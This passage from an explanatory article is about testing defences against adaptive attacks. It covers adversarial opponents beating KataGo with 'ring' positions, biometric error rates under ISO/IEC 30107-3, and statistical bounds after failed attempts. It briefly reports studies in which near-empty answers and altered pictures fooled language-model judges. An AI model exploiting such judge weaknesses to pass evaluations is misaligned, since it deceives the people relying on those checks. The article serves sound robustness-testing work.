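| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A new version of the ring trick | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Another version of the ring trick | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Another version of the ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

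People see the versions of the ring trick as much alike and find them about equally easy to defend against. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo in the nine rounds were probably less robust than they seemed. The opponents trained against them did badly, but the last opponent beat every version, so the earlier opponents' training had probably got stuck. A tester who stops after one failed search can't know whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

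### Whether ability or longer thought helps

The Go results show that a program can be highly skilled at a task without being robust. Searching longer before each move helped. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games when the program took 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096, even after more training. But the results at 65,536 steps show that more search was not a complete defence.

Longer search also increased the computing needed for an attack. Training an opponent to win against 1,024 steps of search took slightly more than four times as much computing as against 256. Athalye and colleagues would not count a mere delay as robustness, and they are right when the delay is a few seconds. But in Go, an attack could take hundreds of days on a graphics processor, which would deter anyone seeking a small prize.

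Evidence from language models in 2025 is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' test of near-empty answers, OpenAI's o1 was among the hardest judges to fool. It reasons at length before it answers, but it also differed from the other judges in many other ways. The larger of two Qwen2.5 judges was easier to fool than the smaller, and reasoning before a vote helped only the larger one.

The comparison tested all of those judges on the same ten answers, so it shows how well they resisted a fixed attack. The altered-picture tests of 2026 used models closer to current ones, and the newer Claude 4.7 did slightly worse than Claude 4.6. Neither result rules out a benefit from size or reasoning, but an owner can't assume that upgrading the model will fix a weakness and needs to test the upgraded model with an attack designed for it.

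### Reporting both kinds of error

A check that rejects everything will pass any attack test. The tester must therefore measure false rejections with the same settings, and biometric testing provides a useful model. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition ISO (2023) published in January of that year, covers the testing of systems that detect masks, photographs and other fakes held up to a sensor. Testers report two rates, which VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* defines as follows:

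APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine attempts classed as attacks / all genuine attempts.

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. A stricter setting usually lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so a seller who quotes only one of them tells buyers little about how well the product works.

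*ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, an unofficial guide, explains that tests need to report a separate error rate for each type of fake. Suppose a face check stops all of 900 printed photographs but only half of 100 pictures shown on a screen. The combined error rate is 5 per cent. An attacker who discovers the difference will use a screen every time, which raises the error rate to 50 per cent.

A fake must also match the right person's face or finger to get into an account. For tests of a whole system, VU Security lists a further rate, which is the share of attacks that end in a match. According to the biometrics company ID R&D, the 2023 edition added a measure called RIAPAR, which is roughly the sum of false accepts and false rejects. This makes it harder for a company to hide how many genuine users its product turns away. But a buyer still needs to see the two rates separately, because a sum of 10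 per cent could mean that the product accepts 1 per cent of attacks and refuses 9 per cent of genuine users, or the reverse.

VU Security also warns that the standard has no levels, although sellers often claim to have reached one. The levels belong to the testing programme of a laboratory called iBeta. A buyer should ask which fakes the laboratory tried and how often each got through. Even good results don't show how well the check would detect types of fake that the laboratory didn't try.

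### What a hundred failed attempts can show

Suppose a laboratory tries 100 masks on a face check and none gets through. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

After 100 attempts without a success, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent. That may not be low enough, because at a rate of 2.95 per cent, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

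The attempts must also be independent. If the laboratory made ten masks and tried each one ten times, the results for a given mask would probably be similar. In the extreme case, where a mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has only ten observations, and the upper limit rises from 3 to 26 per cent.

Even 3,000 independent attempts test a remedy only against the kind of attack that the laboratory sampled, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from that sample. The repaired KataGo won every game against the original opponent. Millions more games would have narrowed the estimate of that opponent's win rate around zero, but they couldn't have been used to predict the 92 per cent it achieved after further training. A report on an adaptive test should therefore include measures of the attackers' effort, such as how many inputs they could submit, how long they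 worked and how many different approaches they tried.

### Testing again after release

Old attacks are still worth keeping, because an owner can rerun them with little effort after each update to make sure that a repaired weakness hasn't returned. Tseng and colleagues found that, over nine rounds of training, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against fixed ones.

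Once designers have used an attack to improve a check, success against that attack is weak evidence that the check will stop the next one. KataGo's developers kept adding new ring positions to its training as online players found them. In February 2024, they also added positions from two of the opponents that Tseng and colleagues had trained. The researchers then trained another opponent against the version released that May. This opponent used a larger, longer ring and won 56 per cent of its games, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps per move.
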